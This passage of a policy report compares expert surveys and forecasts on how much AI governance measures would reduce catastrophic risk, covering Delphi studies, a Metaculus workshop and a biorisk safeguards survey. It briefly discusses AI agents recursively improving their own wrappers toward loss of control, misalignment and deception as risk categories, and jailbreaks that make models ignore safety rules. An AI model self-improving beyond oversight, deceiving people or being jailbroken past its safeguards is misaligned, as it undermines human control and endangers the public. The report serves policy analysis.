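She would reasonably call voluntary standards slightly more promising, even though she believes audits would reduce the risk by 15 times as much. The bottom row is useful to a campaigner choosing where to spend effort, and the top row to a legislator deciding how to vote on an audit bill. The nuclear study by Williams, Karger and colleagues asked separately about a policy's chance of adoption and its effect.

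Political pessimism may not be the whole explanation, since the panel also had doubts about whether the measures were desirable. Experts might object to mandatory audits, for instance, because they think that nobody yet knows how to test for the most serious dangers, or that a company would treat a passed audit as permission to stop looking. ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), a brief third-party summary of the study, reports that the experts rated nearly all the categories as desirable but questioned their feasibility in the current political environment. RAND's own account, which is the better authority, describes most categories as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility.

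The panel became more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories over the rounds. This can happen in a Delphi study because participants persuade one another. Political events may also have contributed, since Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI the same day.

Dropouts can also produce such a shift without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 12 of 24 experts consider a measure feasible in the first round, and eight of those 12 then leave the study. Four of the remaining 16 still consider it feasible, so support has fallen from 50% to 25%. ThinkTankWeekly reports a panel of 16 rather than 24. That might be the number who finished, or it could be a mistake.

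Judgements about political feasibility go out of date faster than judgements about how a measure would work. The export controls on two of Anthropic's models came about 16 months after the panel finished. They were a severe restriction, though not the comprehensive action whose prospects the experts had doubted. An expert who rated restrictions poorly because she thought Washington would never impose them might now rate them higher, even if her view of their effect on risk hasn't changed.

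### Desirable and probable policies in Europe

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), a European study, used separate scales for desirability and probability. It was a Policy Delphi, a variant of the Delphi method in which researchers try to bring out disagreements and the reasons for them instead of steering the panel towards consensus. In April 2024 the researchers invited 203 experts from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Of these, 22 answered the first round and 19 the second, with 12 answering both. The study therefore had 29 respondents, very few of them from industry.

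In the first round, the experts rated statements about the future from "very unlikely" to "very likely" and from "very undesirable" to "very desirable". Of the panel, 86% thought it desirable that robust global governance of AI would exist by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought it likely. Another statement was that governments would severely restrict the development and deployment of larger and more capable models, including open-source ones, because of safety concerns. The panel was more divided on this, with 48% rating it desirable and 24% undesirable. On likelihood, 46% thought it unlikely and most of the others chose the midpoint. About 22 people answered, so each accounts for nearly five percentage points.

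The gap between what experts want and what they expect also appears outside Europe. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035. Only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. In the European panel, 81% thought AI was likely or very likely to develop too fast for governments over the next ten years.

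Ojanen and colleagues asked about the probability of policies and trends, not of a catastrophe. Someone who rates a global treaty as very desirable and very unlikely has not said how many disasters it would prevent.

The European and RAND results also differ on self-regulation, but the two views are compatible. When Ojanen and colleagues asked in the second round whether EU policy should continue to rely on industry self-regulation, 80% disagreed, while voluntary standards were among the American panel's favourite options. The EU had just passed the AI Act, so the European experts could compare self-regulation with an existing law. The American experts expected no comprehensive federal law, and in that situation a voluntary standard may be the best measure available.

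The same panel can appear to value a measure more or less depending on how the question is asked. The European experts considered citizen participation in AI governance highly desirable when they rated it alone, but it came last when they had to rank it against other priorities. Respondents can give every item on a rating scale the top score, whereas a ranking makes them choose between items. However, some of the experts complained about having to rank options they considered equally important, and the researchers dropped ranking questions from the second round.

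### Slowing or stopping frontier development

Larger surveys of AI researchers tend to ask about the general direction of policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, meaning work on the most capable models. This is striking because their careers depend on the field. But the figure combines slowing and stopping, which could have very different effects. It would include both a researcher who wants companies to take a few more months over each release and one who wants a permanent ban.

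An earlier survey, reported by Tech Brew (2025), found that AI researchers' views varied widely. Those who believed artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development. They also saw more benefits than risks overall, so it is hard to tell whether they thought slowing down would be pointless or harmful.

People who want a slowdown may still doubt that one can be arranged. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured a slower pace, but were concerned about whether an international agreement was feasible. A survey of approval alone would count both men as supporters of a slowdown, even though they might rate the same policy poorly on a scale like RAND's.

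An open letter also measures approval, but without drawing a sample. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They asked for the ability to slow down, which is a weaker request than asking for a slowdown. One signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". That is a good reason to sign even without any idea of how much a slowdown would reduce the risk. The number of signatures also doesn't show how many employees read the statement and decided not to sign.

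Survey results also depend on who chooses to respond. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take a survey that included a question about human extinction. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, one of them, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many took an "existential-risk perspective". If researchers who share his view tend to stay away, respondents will be more worried than the field as a whole, and probably more favourable to measures against the risk.

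### Why agreement does not give a risk shift

A simple model shows how little a respondent's agreement reveals about the size of an effect. Suppose she supports a measure whenever she thinks that its benefits exceed its costs. Let *r* be the fall in the probability of a catastrophe that she expects from the measure, in percentage points, so that the risk shift is −*r*. Let *V* be the value she places on each point of reduction, *B* the measure's other benefits and *C* its costs. She agrees when

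**V × r + B > C**, or equivalently **r > (C − B) / V**.

Her agreement therefore shows only that *r* is above some threshold, which an agreement survey doesn't record. If the measure's other benefits cover its costs, the threshold is zero or below, so she can support the measure while expecting it to do nothing about catastrophes, or even to make them slightly more likely. For example, she might support incident reporting because it protects consumers.

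Respondents may agree more with a measure that they expect to reduce risk less. In a hypothetical case, a respondent would accept a cost of $10 billion for each percentage point of risk reduction and ignores other benefits. She expects an incident-reporting rule to lower the risk by 0.01 points, which is worth $100 million to her, and to cost $50 million, so she agrees with it. She expects a two-year pause to lower the risk by 3 points, which is worth $30 billion to her, and to cost $200 billion, so she disagrees with it. She therefore rates the rule above the pause, although she expects the pause to reduce the risk 300 times as much.

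Asking about effectiveness, as Uuk and colleagues did, removes most of the problem with costs, but it doesn't settle how large a reduction in risk counts as effective. Suppose ten experts each call a measure effective if they expect it to lower the risk at all. Nine expect whistleblower protections to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and one expects no change. Five expect a licensing law to lower it by 4 points, and five expect no change. The protections would then get 90% agreement and the law only 50%, even though the average expected reduction is 0.09 points for the protections and 2 points for the law.

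A respondent may choose "strongly agree" rather than "agree" because she expects a safety measure to have a large effect, or because she is certain it will have a small one, so her choice doesn't show how large an effect she expects. General goodwill towards safety rules may also raise all of her ratings.

Researchers could try to convert ratings into probabilities by asking some respondents for both. Saeri and colleagues got probabilities of catastrophe from a large panel, which suggests that many respondents would be willing to answer. But a conversion that worked for one measure might fail for another. In the model, the threshold for "agree" is low for a measure that imposes little burden and high for one that imposes a heavy burden, so a rule derived from ratings of incident reporting would give the wrong answer for a pause. To estimate how much a pause would change the risk, researchers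 would have to ask about it directly.

### What agreement is good for

Rating scales are quick to fill in, so a survey can cover many practices and still get answers from busy people. Schuett and colleagues asked about 50 practices, whereas the nuclear study asked each person about nine policies. Their respondents included Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and Jason Matheny of RAND. Respondents also suggested 50 further practices, so such a survey is an easy way to find out what a longer study should cover.

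A survey like this is also good at detecting consensus, which governments have reason to care about. A regulator that wants to require risk assessments before deployment can expect little opposition from specialists, including those at the companies it would regulate. Uuk and colleagues had this kind of use in mind. The EU was drafting codes of practice to help companies comply with the AI Act, and its officials had to decide which measures to include. They could reasonably have started with those that most experts considered both effective and feasible.

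Ratings of effectiveness provide some evidence about whether a measure raises or lowers risk. If at least 70% of experts agree that incident reporting would effectively reduce each of four risks, most of them presumably don't think it would increase any of those risks. The evidence is weaker for thresholds that trigger a halt, because for at least one of the risks, barely half of the experts agreed that such thresholds would be effective.

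Experts' agreement with a measure also reflects its drawbacks, which an estimate of the change in risk leaves out. A measure that lowered the probability of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points might still be a bad idea if it required constant surveillance of everyone who owned a computer. An expert's rejection of that measure is useful to the government, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the measure wouldn't reduce the risk.

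Some researchers defend surveys of AI experts without claiming that they predict anything. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team says the answers were valuable because they showed what people who influence the technology currently think. People who consider numerical forecasts of AI catastrophe worthless might prefer agreement surveys because respondents don't have to invent a number. But a respondent who agrees that a law would effectively reduce the risk of catastrophe has still guessed at its effect, and it is harder for others to tell how large an effect she had in mind or to check her guess later.

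Agreement may be most useful in diplomacy, where a measure needs the support of more than one government. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes surveying experts in the United States and China about the risks of AI and the most promising methods against each. According to the paper, many answers would probably contradict each other, with no clear majority at present, but the survey could uncover unexpected common ground within and between the two countries. Negotiators could begin with measures that experts on both sides already support, even if their estimates of how much each measure reduces the risk differ widely.

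## What numbers have forecasters given for named measures?

Two groups have given numerical estimates of how much named AI policies would change outcomes, which agreement surveys can't provide. At a workshop in 2023, forecasters and AI experts estimated how limits on models and computing power would affect developments that might lead to a catastrophe. In a survey from December 2024 to February 2025, biologists, biosecurity specialists and superforecasters estimated how a set of safeguards would affect the risk of a deadly epidemic. Only the epidemic survey produced estimates of how much the risk of a large-scale disaster would change.

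### The AI Pathways workshop

*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes a two-day event that Metaculus organised with the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the pause letter. About 20 people took part, including specialists in AI and AI policy and Metaculus's professional forecasters. On average, only five or six answered each question, so one person changing their forecast can move the median a long way. Metaculus describes the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience".

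The organisers began by writing four scenarios for 2030. Two turn out well. In one, society has halted AI at roughly the level of 2023, and in the other, an international body controls a single superintelligent system and prevents rivals from being built. In the remaining two, companies develop powerful systems in competition or in secret, and humanity dies out or declines steeply. None of the four describes a world in which many developers continue to advance AI and all goes well. Participants who spent two days with these scenarios may have found it easier to imagine how restrictions would help than how they might do harm.

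Much of the discussion was about agents. Programmers had just released Auto-GPT and BabyAGI. Each is a *wrapper*, a program that turns a language model into an agent by calling it repeatedly so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. Participants considered whether such an agent might improve its own wrapper, then use the better wrapper to make further improvements, a process they called recursive self-improvement.

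One way to prevent recursive self-improvement through wrappers would be to restrict the application programming interface (API) through which other programs send requests to a model. A rule could forbid the calls that let a model work on itself. The median forecast of the chance of such self-improvement was 90% without API restrictions and 67% with them.

Participants also considered "export controls" on models. Despite the name, this was an open-weight restriction that would have made it illegal for anyone in the United States to open-source a language model above a certain level of capability. The estimated chance of recursive self-improvement was 60% with both policies in place and 90% with one or neither.

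The 23-point drop in the chance under API restrictions may be partly due to export controls, even though adding export controls lowers the chance by only another 7 points. Participants gave a 7% chance that the United States would have API restrictions by 2027 and a 5% chance that it would have both policies. If those figures are right, most of the futures with API restrictions have export controls too. The table shows what this implies for 1,000 possible futures.

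| Policies by 2027 | Futures | With recursive self-improvement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| API restrictions and export controls | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| API restrictions only | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| All futures with API restrictions | 70 | 47 | 67% |
| No API restrictions | 930 | 837 | 90% |

The 85% is the figure needed to make the others consistent, and nobody forecast it directly. On this reading, API restrictions alone lower the chance by 5 points, and export controls lower it by a further 25. That is plausible, because a developer who can download a powerful model and run it on her own computers doesn't need a company's API. But participants may have been imagining API restrictions alone when they answered 67%, in which case the more obvious reading is correct. The medians come from only five or six people, too few to determine which reading is right.

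The forecasts are also conditional, so they may mix the effect of API restrictions with what forecasters would infer from their adoption. Participants repeatedly said that governments would be more likely to act after a "warning shot", an alarming but limited AI disaster.

### From self-improvement to catastrophe

Recursive self-improvement is an intermediate outcome, which participants considered important because they thought it might lead to a loss of control. But a wrapper that improves itself could also simply get better at a task such as booking flights. Participants gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. If recursive self-improvement has a nearly 90% chance, their estimates imply that it would lead to a catastrophe on that scale by 2030 in at most about one case in 44.

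Together, the forecasts give a rough upper limit on how much API restrictions would reduce the risk. Suppose that every such catastrophe happens through self-improving wrappers, that API restrictions help only by preventing those wrappers, and that all the forecasts cover the same period. The probability of catastrophe would then be about 2.0% without the restrictions and 1.5% with them, a fall of half a percentage point. If catastrophes have nothing to do with wrappers, the restrictions would not change the risk. The workshop's 23-point reduction is compatible with both results, so quoting it as a reduction in catastrophic risk overstates the effect at least fortyfold under these assumptions.

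Metaculus concludes that promoting API restrictions could have a large impact if one thinks that self-improving agents are a significant worry. Based on the forecasts, however, an advocate who raised the chance of API restrictions from 7% to 17% would lower the chance of recursive self-improvement by only 2.3 percentage points.

### Compute limits and the number of developers

Workshop participants estimated how a cap on the compute that developers may use in a training run would affect the chance that more than ten organisations would be at the frontier of AI in 2030. Metaculus gives the two answers in a footnote, as "51% vs 68%", without labelling them. Metaculus says in the main text that participants expected restrictions to increase the number of frontier developers slightly, so 51% must be the chance without restrictions and 68% the chance with them.

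Participants reasoned that a cap would stop the leading companies from pulling ahead on compute, making it easier for others to keep up. More companies at the frontier could intensify the race, but the group that studied the question agreed that the benefits of slower progress would probably outweigh any harm from racing. It gave no number for the net effect. The 17-point rise alone therefore doesn't show that compute limits increase the risk.

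Some of the rise may come from how frontier developers were counted. Elsewhere in the workshop, an organisation counted as at the forefront of "transformative" AI if it had trained a model with at least a tenth of the compute used for the first transformative system. If participants applied a similar rule here, a cap on training compute would have lowered the threshold for being at the frontier, and the number of frontier developers could triple without any company becoming more capable. For example, if the largest training run uses 10²⁸ operations, only developers who can manage 10²⁷ are at the frontier, but if the law caps training at 10²⁶, anyone who can manage 10²⁵ is.

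The answers also fit poorly with another of the workshop's forecasts. The median estimate for the number of organisations at the forefront of transformative AI was four, and the upper quartile was seven, which suggests that more than ten was unlikely. Yet the forecast chance of more than ten organisations at the frontier in 2030 was above 50%, even without a cap. The two questions may refer to different times, and different people may have answered them, but the discrepancy is still a reason not to rely on either forecast.

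For most other policies, participants estimated only the chance of adoption, not how much safer the policy would make the world. They gave a 15% chance to compulsory reporting of large training runs by 2026, and a 7% chance to compulsory firmware that tracks how chips are used by 2028. They expected neither to have much effect on the number of frontier developers. They also gave a 16% chance to a treaty by 2030 in which the United States and China would let each other see their large training runs.

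### The biorisk study

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) came much closer to measuring a change in risk. In it, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. They gave estimates first without any assumption about AI, then assuming AI had acquired particular abilities, and then assuming safeguards were also in place. The table shows the experts' median answers.

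| What the experts had to assume | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI has enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI has enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, and the safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

The median risk falls by 0.85 percentage points between the bottom two rows, a relative reduction of 68%. AI had raised the risk by 0.95 points, from 0.3% to 1.25%, so the safeguards removed about 89% of the risk that AI added. The 68% and 89% figures are ratios of medians, so they may not match the reduction that a typical expert expected.

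In July 2025, TIME combined figures from two different scenarios in the study. It reported that AI could raise the annual risk to 1.5% and that safeguards could bring it back down to 0.4%, which would be a relative reduction of 73%. But the 1.5% comes from the scenario about the troubleshooting test, and the 0.4% comes from the one about influenza. The mistake is easy to make because the paper's abstract also puts these two figures close together without mentioning the 1.25%.

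The 89% is correct only if the safeguards would do nothing about the 0.3% risk that exists without the new AI abilities. But one of the safeguards, requiring companies that make DNA to check their orders, would also hinder a terrorist who had never used a chatbot. If it reduced the original risk to 0.2%, for instance, then 0.2 points of the remaining 0.4% would be due to AI, and the safeguards would have removed 79% of the added risk.

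The shift of 0.85 points also assumes that AI will have the abilities described in the survey by 2028, though most experts expected them to arrive between 2030 and 2040. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert put the risk for 2028 at only 0.3%, so safeguards could lower that estimate by at most 0.3 points. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the Forecasting Research Institute soon found that one model had already reached the virology threshold. However, the test measured troubleshooting knowledge, and a novice needs more than that to make influenza in a laboratory.

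### What was in the package

Published descriptions differ on which safeguards would achieve the 0.4%. The Forecasting Research Institute lists two in its memo's summary of key findings. AI companies would implement "anti-jailbreaking measures", and the law would require makers of synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) to screen their customers and orders. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules.

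The body of the memo adds a much more controversial requirement, that the most capable AI models be "proprietary (closed weights)". It also includes safeguards against jailbreaking and specifies that "major economies" would impose the screening rule. TIME, whose journalist had early access to the study, also lists limits on open-weight models among the safeguards. The shorter version is probably just an abbreviation, since the longer one is more specific and closely resembles TIME's description.

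The difference matters for policy because companies could adopt anti-jailbreaking measures tomorrow without a new law, while a requirement for closed weights would forbid some developers from releasing their best models the way they prefer. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can strip out its safeguards, so the experts' answers don't support the conclusion that governments can get nearly all of the 89% reduction while leaving open models alone. A reader could wrongly draw that conclusion from the short version.

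The question also doesn't specify when the weights would be closed. If half of non-experts can already make influenza with the help of a model that anyone can download, a law about future models would not take that ability away. If they rely on a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can still block dangerous requests. An expert who pictured the first situation would have expected much less from the package than one who pictured the second.

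### Two barriers in a row

Restrictions on AI models make it harder to learn how to produce a virus, and screening makes it harder to buy the genetic material. An attacker who needs both the knowledge and the material has to get past both safeguards, so the effect of each depends on whether the other is already in place.

This simple illustration assumes that each safeguard alone stops the same share of the attacks that AI makes possible, and that the two act independently. Each would have to stop about 68% of those attacks for the pair to leave 0.1 of the 0.95 points of added risk. The first safeguard adopted would lower the total risk from 1.25% to about 0.61%, a fall of 0.64 points. The second would lower it to 0.4%, a fall of 0.21 points. A government that already had screening would gain only about a third as much from model safeguards as one that had neither, even though the two are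 equally effective.

The real effects may be far less equal. Two experts could both answer 0.4% for the package but disagree about which measure provides the benefit. One could expect all of it to come from screening, reasoning that somebody will always find a new jailbreak. The other could expect all of it to come from safeguards on the models, reasoning that an attacker could order from a company in a country without a screening law.

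Some companies already screen, which makes it harder to estimate what would happen without a legal requirement. According to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, an industry consortium has promoted checks on customers and orders, but for decades these remained largely voluntary in the United States. The Biden administration then made federal research money conditional on buying from companies that comply with its screening framework, and a later Trump administration order called for stronger enforcement and wider coverage. An expert who expected most large companies to be screening by 2028 anyway would count only screening by the remaining companies as an effect of a legal requirement.

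### Who gave the estimates, and how far they disagreed

The 46 experts included people from leading molecular biology laboratories, biosecurity think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They are sensible people to ask, but some probably work on the safeguards they were judging. The superforecasters are a useful check because most have no professional stake in DNA screening. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the two groups gave similar estimates of the added risk from AI, and that both expected safeguards to nearly cancel it.

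Medians can hide wide disagreement among forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a similar disaster in 2028, a human-caused outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters answered 0.005% or less, and another quarter answered 1% or more, at least 200 times as much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.005% may see little reason to pay for safeguards, even if they think the safeguards would remove almost all of it.

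Unlike the AI Pathways workshop, the later survey provides a numerical link between an intermediate outcome and a disaster, though it contains no question about policy. It accompanied a randomised trial in which novices attempted three basic laboratory tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how likely an outbreak would be if a future trial with newer AI models produced various results.

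| Novices with AI who complete all three tasks | Median risk of an outbreak |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

The bottom row resembles the biorisk study's scenario in which half of non-experts can make influenza, and the answers are almost the same, 1.3% and 1.25%. This is modest evidence that the earlier figure wasn't a fluke, although the same organisation ran both surveys and the tasks in the trial are easier than making influenza.

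Based on these figures, a safeguard on models would have to cut novices' success rate from 50% to about 10% to bring the risk down to 0.4%, if nothing is done about DNA orders. This estimate assumes that the risk rises in a straight line between the top two rows. It also assumes that the forecasts reflect only the risk caused by novices' skills. Forecasters may have raised their estimates partly because a trial in which half of novices succeeded would also be evidence of how far AI had advanced.

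The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. The trial, which used models from the summer of 2025, found that AI gave novices no significant help. After learning this, the forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a repeat in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If those forecasts are right, AI will still add little to the risk from novices at the end of the decade, so a safeguard against AI-assisted novices would reduce risk only slightly. The safeguard would be useful mainly if the forecasters were wrong about the pace of progress, as many forecasters have been.

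*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases, expert opinion and a simple model to estimate the risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the annual risk might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report equates this rise with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies that an average epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people. The rise of 0.85 percentage points happens to equal the reduction that the biorisk experts expected from their safeguards. If the epidemics they had in mind were equally deadly, the safeguards would save an average of about 12,000 lives a year in the scenario the experts were asked to imagine.

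### Which of the five kinds of measure have an estimate

Most prominent proposals for governing AI have no estimates comparable to the epidemic figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, for example, asked AI experts when the United States, Britain or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The same experts estimated the risk of a global catastrophe, but in a separate question. Some of them expected warning events to lead to protective laws before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity, so their catastrophe forecasts already include the benefits of unspecified laws.

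Saeri and colleagues ran the largest panel to have compared a world with safeguards to one without, but it considered "pragmatic" mitigation in general rather than any named measure. Even with that mitigation, the experts gave each of 24 kinds of risk more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, and gave five of them more than a 10% chance.

The closest figure for compulsory evaluations is a single organisation's judgement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) cites a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI development at full speed has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe. The probability would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated the risk from each company and the government capped that risk. This fall of about 35 points is much larger than any in the biorisk study, but it comes from a scenario, not a survey of independent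 forecasters.

To calibrate its own model, the paper then assumes that a different policy, a 12-month pause during which computing power stops growing, would also lower the risk to 40%. The paper states this assumption and calls the numbers illustrative, but a reader who came across the figure elsewhere could easily mistake it for an estimate of the effect of a one-year pause.

| Measure | Group estimate of a risk shift | Closest published figures |
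|---|---|---|
| Licensing | None known | Chance that a major government restricts a model's release by 2030: 50% (Forecasting Research Institute) |
| Compute reporting | None known | Chance of adoption by 2026: 15%; little effect on the number of frontier developers (Metaculus) |
| Pause | None known | Catastrophe falls from 75% to 40%, assumed in order to calibrate a model (*Agreements Have a Clock*). A cap on training compute raises the chance of more than ten frontier developers from 51% to 68% (Metaculus) |
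| Evaluation mandates | None known | Catastrophe falls from 75% to 40% if the government also caps the risk, one organisation's judgement (*Agreements Have a Clock*) |
| Open-weight restrictions | Only as part of a package | Annual risk of a deadly epidemic falls from 1.25% to 0.4%, with anti-jailbreaking measures and DNA screening (Forecasting Research Institute). Recursive self-improvement falls from 90% to 60%, with API restrictions (Metaculus) |

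The measures with estimates, which are DNA screening, closed weights and API restrictions, each block a step that an attacker or an AI agent would have to take, so a forecaster can ask how often that step matters and how often the block would hold. Licensing, reporting and evaluations mostly give officials information or the power to refuse permission. To estimate their effect, a forecaster has to predict what the officials would learn, which models they would stop, and whether those would have been the dangerous ones.

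## How large are the claimed reductions, in percentage points and in proportion?

Few specific measures have a group estimate of their effect, so the fullest evidence on the size of reductions comes from the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, in which experts judged mitigation in general. For the seven AI risks with published probabilities before and after mitigation, the panel expected mitigation to lower the probability of catastrophe by 5 to 10 percentage points, a proportional reduction of 29% to 58%. The seven risks rank somewhat differently by percentage points than by proportion. The two figures differ much more when respondents start from very different estimates of the danger.

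### The 272-expert Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues took their 24 risks from the AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 documented risks into these categories. The categories range from toxic content and discrimination to environmental harm, misalignment (AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones) and "dangerous capabilities" such as deception and weapons design. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts finished all of them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people contributed to each estimate.

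For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely each level was over the next five years. "Severe" covered up to a million deaths or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" covered the million deaths or $100 billion already mentioned, as well as comparable harm in eight other areas, such as a global collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state. MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, notes that experts had to use the highest level that any type of harm reached. A disaster that killed nobody but cost $200 billion would therefore count as catastrophic.

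The researchers originally set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial run because some AI risks may already cause more damage than that every year. This left no level for a loss of $50 billion, so an expert who expected one had to round it up to catastrophic or down to severe.

Experts divided their points twice, once for each scenario. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no further safeguards specific to AI. The researchers deliberately kept the description of the second scenario, "pragmatic mitigations", short because they worried that a more specific one, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor experts on a number whose practical meaning was unclear even to them.

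In a written explanation of their estimates for discrimination by AI systems, one expert gave 70 points to substantial harm and 30 to severe harm under business as usual. With mitigations such as bias audits and human oversight, the figures were 60 and 20. The probability of severe harm fell by 10 percentage points, or a third. The expert expected companies to apply the safeguards unevenly and some to evade them under competitive pressure.

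### The falls in points and in proportion

The table shows the panel's mean probability of a catastrophe by 2030 from each of the seven risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 points | 58% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 points | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 points | 43% |
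| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 8 points | 47% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7 points | 39% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 6 points | 45% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 5 points | 29% |

The relative reductions are calculated from rounded probabilities, and the 17% for misalignment is the sum of the remaining 9% and the 8-point fall. The 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information come from PPC Land, a trade news site. These two figures warrant some caution because the same article misreports which risk experts most often named as a top concern.

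Competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities tie for the largest reduction in percentage points. Competitive dynamics is well ahead in proportion, where false information rises from sixth place to third. The order in the middle of the table means little because the published figures are rounded. A published 12% could be anything from 11.5% to 12.5%, so the relative reduction for weapons and cyberattacks could be anywhere from 40% to 45%. Only competitive dynamics at the top and environmental harm at the bottom are clearly separated from the rest.

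Surprisingly, the largest reduction was for competitive dynamics, in which companies or countries race to deploy AI before it is safe. Saeri and colleagues argue that this competition discourages developers from taking precautions. The scenario's wording may explain the result, because experts had to assume that companies and governments would make an effort to address the risks. If they all do so, there is already less of a race. That effort would reduce environmental harm less, because data centres use a lot of electricity however carefully companies test their models.

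Because no risk fell below 5%, the six that started at 10% or less each fell by at most 5 points and by at most half. But a mean of 5% doesn't imply that a typical expert answered 5%. If nine experts in ten answered 0% and the tenth answered 50%, the mean would also be 5%.

The estimates are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities under business as usual runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, a range about as wide as the estimated fall. The direction of the change is better established, because the same people judged both scenarios. Mean severity on the five-point scale fell for all 24 risks, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, and every fall was statistically significant. The falls may be similar partly because respondents applied a general attitude to mitigation to every risk.

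The first four reductions in the table can't meaningfully be added to give a total of 37 points, because the categories overlap. A biological weapon designed with AI, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release about the study, reports that the researchers warned against combining the probabilities for this reason.

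### Why the larger risks fell further

The largest falls in percentage points were for risks that started high. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may believe these risks are easier to reduce, or that mitigations against them may already be under way. The pattern may also partly reflect how far each probability has room to fall, since a 20% risk can fall by 10 points but a 6% risk can fall by at most 6.

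If mitigation removed 45% of every risk, the risk from dangerous capabilities would fall by 9.7 percentage points and the risk from false information by 5.8, almost exactly the reductions experts estimated. Headroom alone could therefore explain the gap between those two. But the risk from competitive dynamics would fall by 7.5 points, while experts estimated nearly 10, and the risk from environmental harm would fall by 7.7, while they estimated 5. Experts therefore probably did think that some risks were easier to reduce than others.

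Even where the calculation fits, tractability could still explain the estimates. One expert might have thought hard about how to control dangerous capabilities, concluded that pragmatic measures would remove 45% of the risk, and reached a similar figure for false information through completely different reasoning. Another might have cut every answer by a little less than half without thinking about particular measures. Both would have given the same numbers. The researchers asked for two probability distributions per risk but never asked how effective or feasible any specific mitigation would be.

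The explanation about mitigations already under way also depends on how experts understood the scenarios. Business as usual includes existing practices, so a safeguard that companies already use should lower the risk equally in both scenarios. It would widen the gap only if experts counted it in the second scenario alone. They might have done this with a safeguard that a company had announced but not finished, since it could reasonably belong in either.

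Saeri and colleagues suggest a further Delphi study on how effective particular mitigations are and how tractable the risks are. Such a study could separate headroom from tractability by fixing the baseline. Researchers could ask experts how much a given safeguard would reduce the risk from cyberattacks if that risk were 20%, and how much if it were 5%, then ask the same questions about misalignment. If experts expected a larger proportional reduction for one risk than for the other at the same baseline, headroom could not explain the difference.

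### The same proportion from different starting points

An absolute reduction is the baseline multiplied by the relative reduction:

**absolute reduction = baseline × relative reduction**

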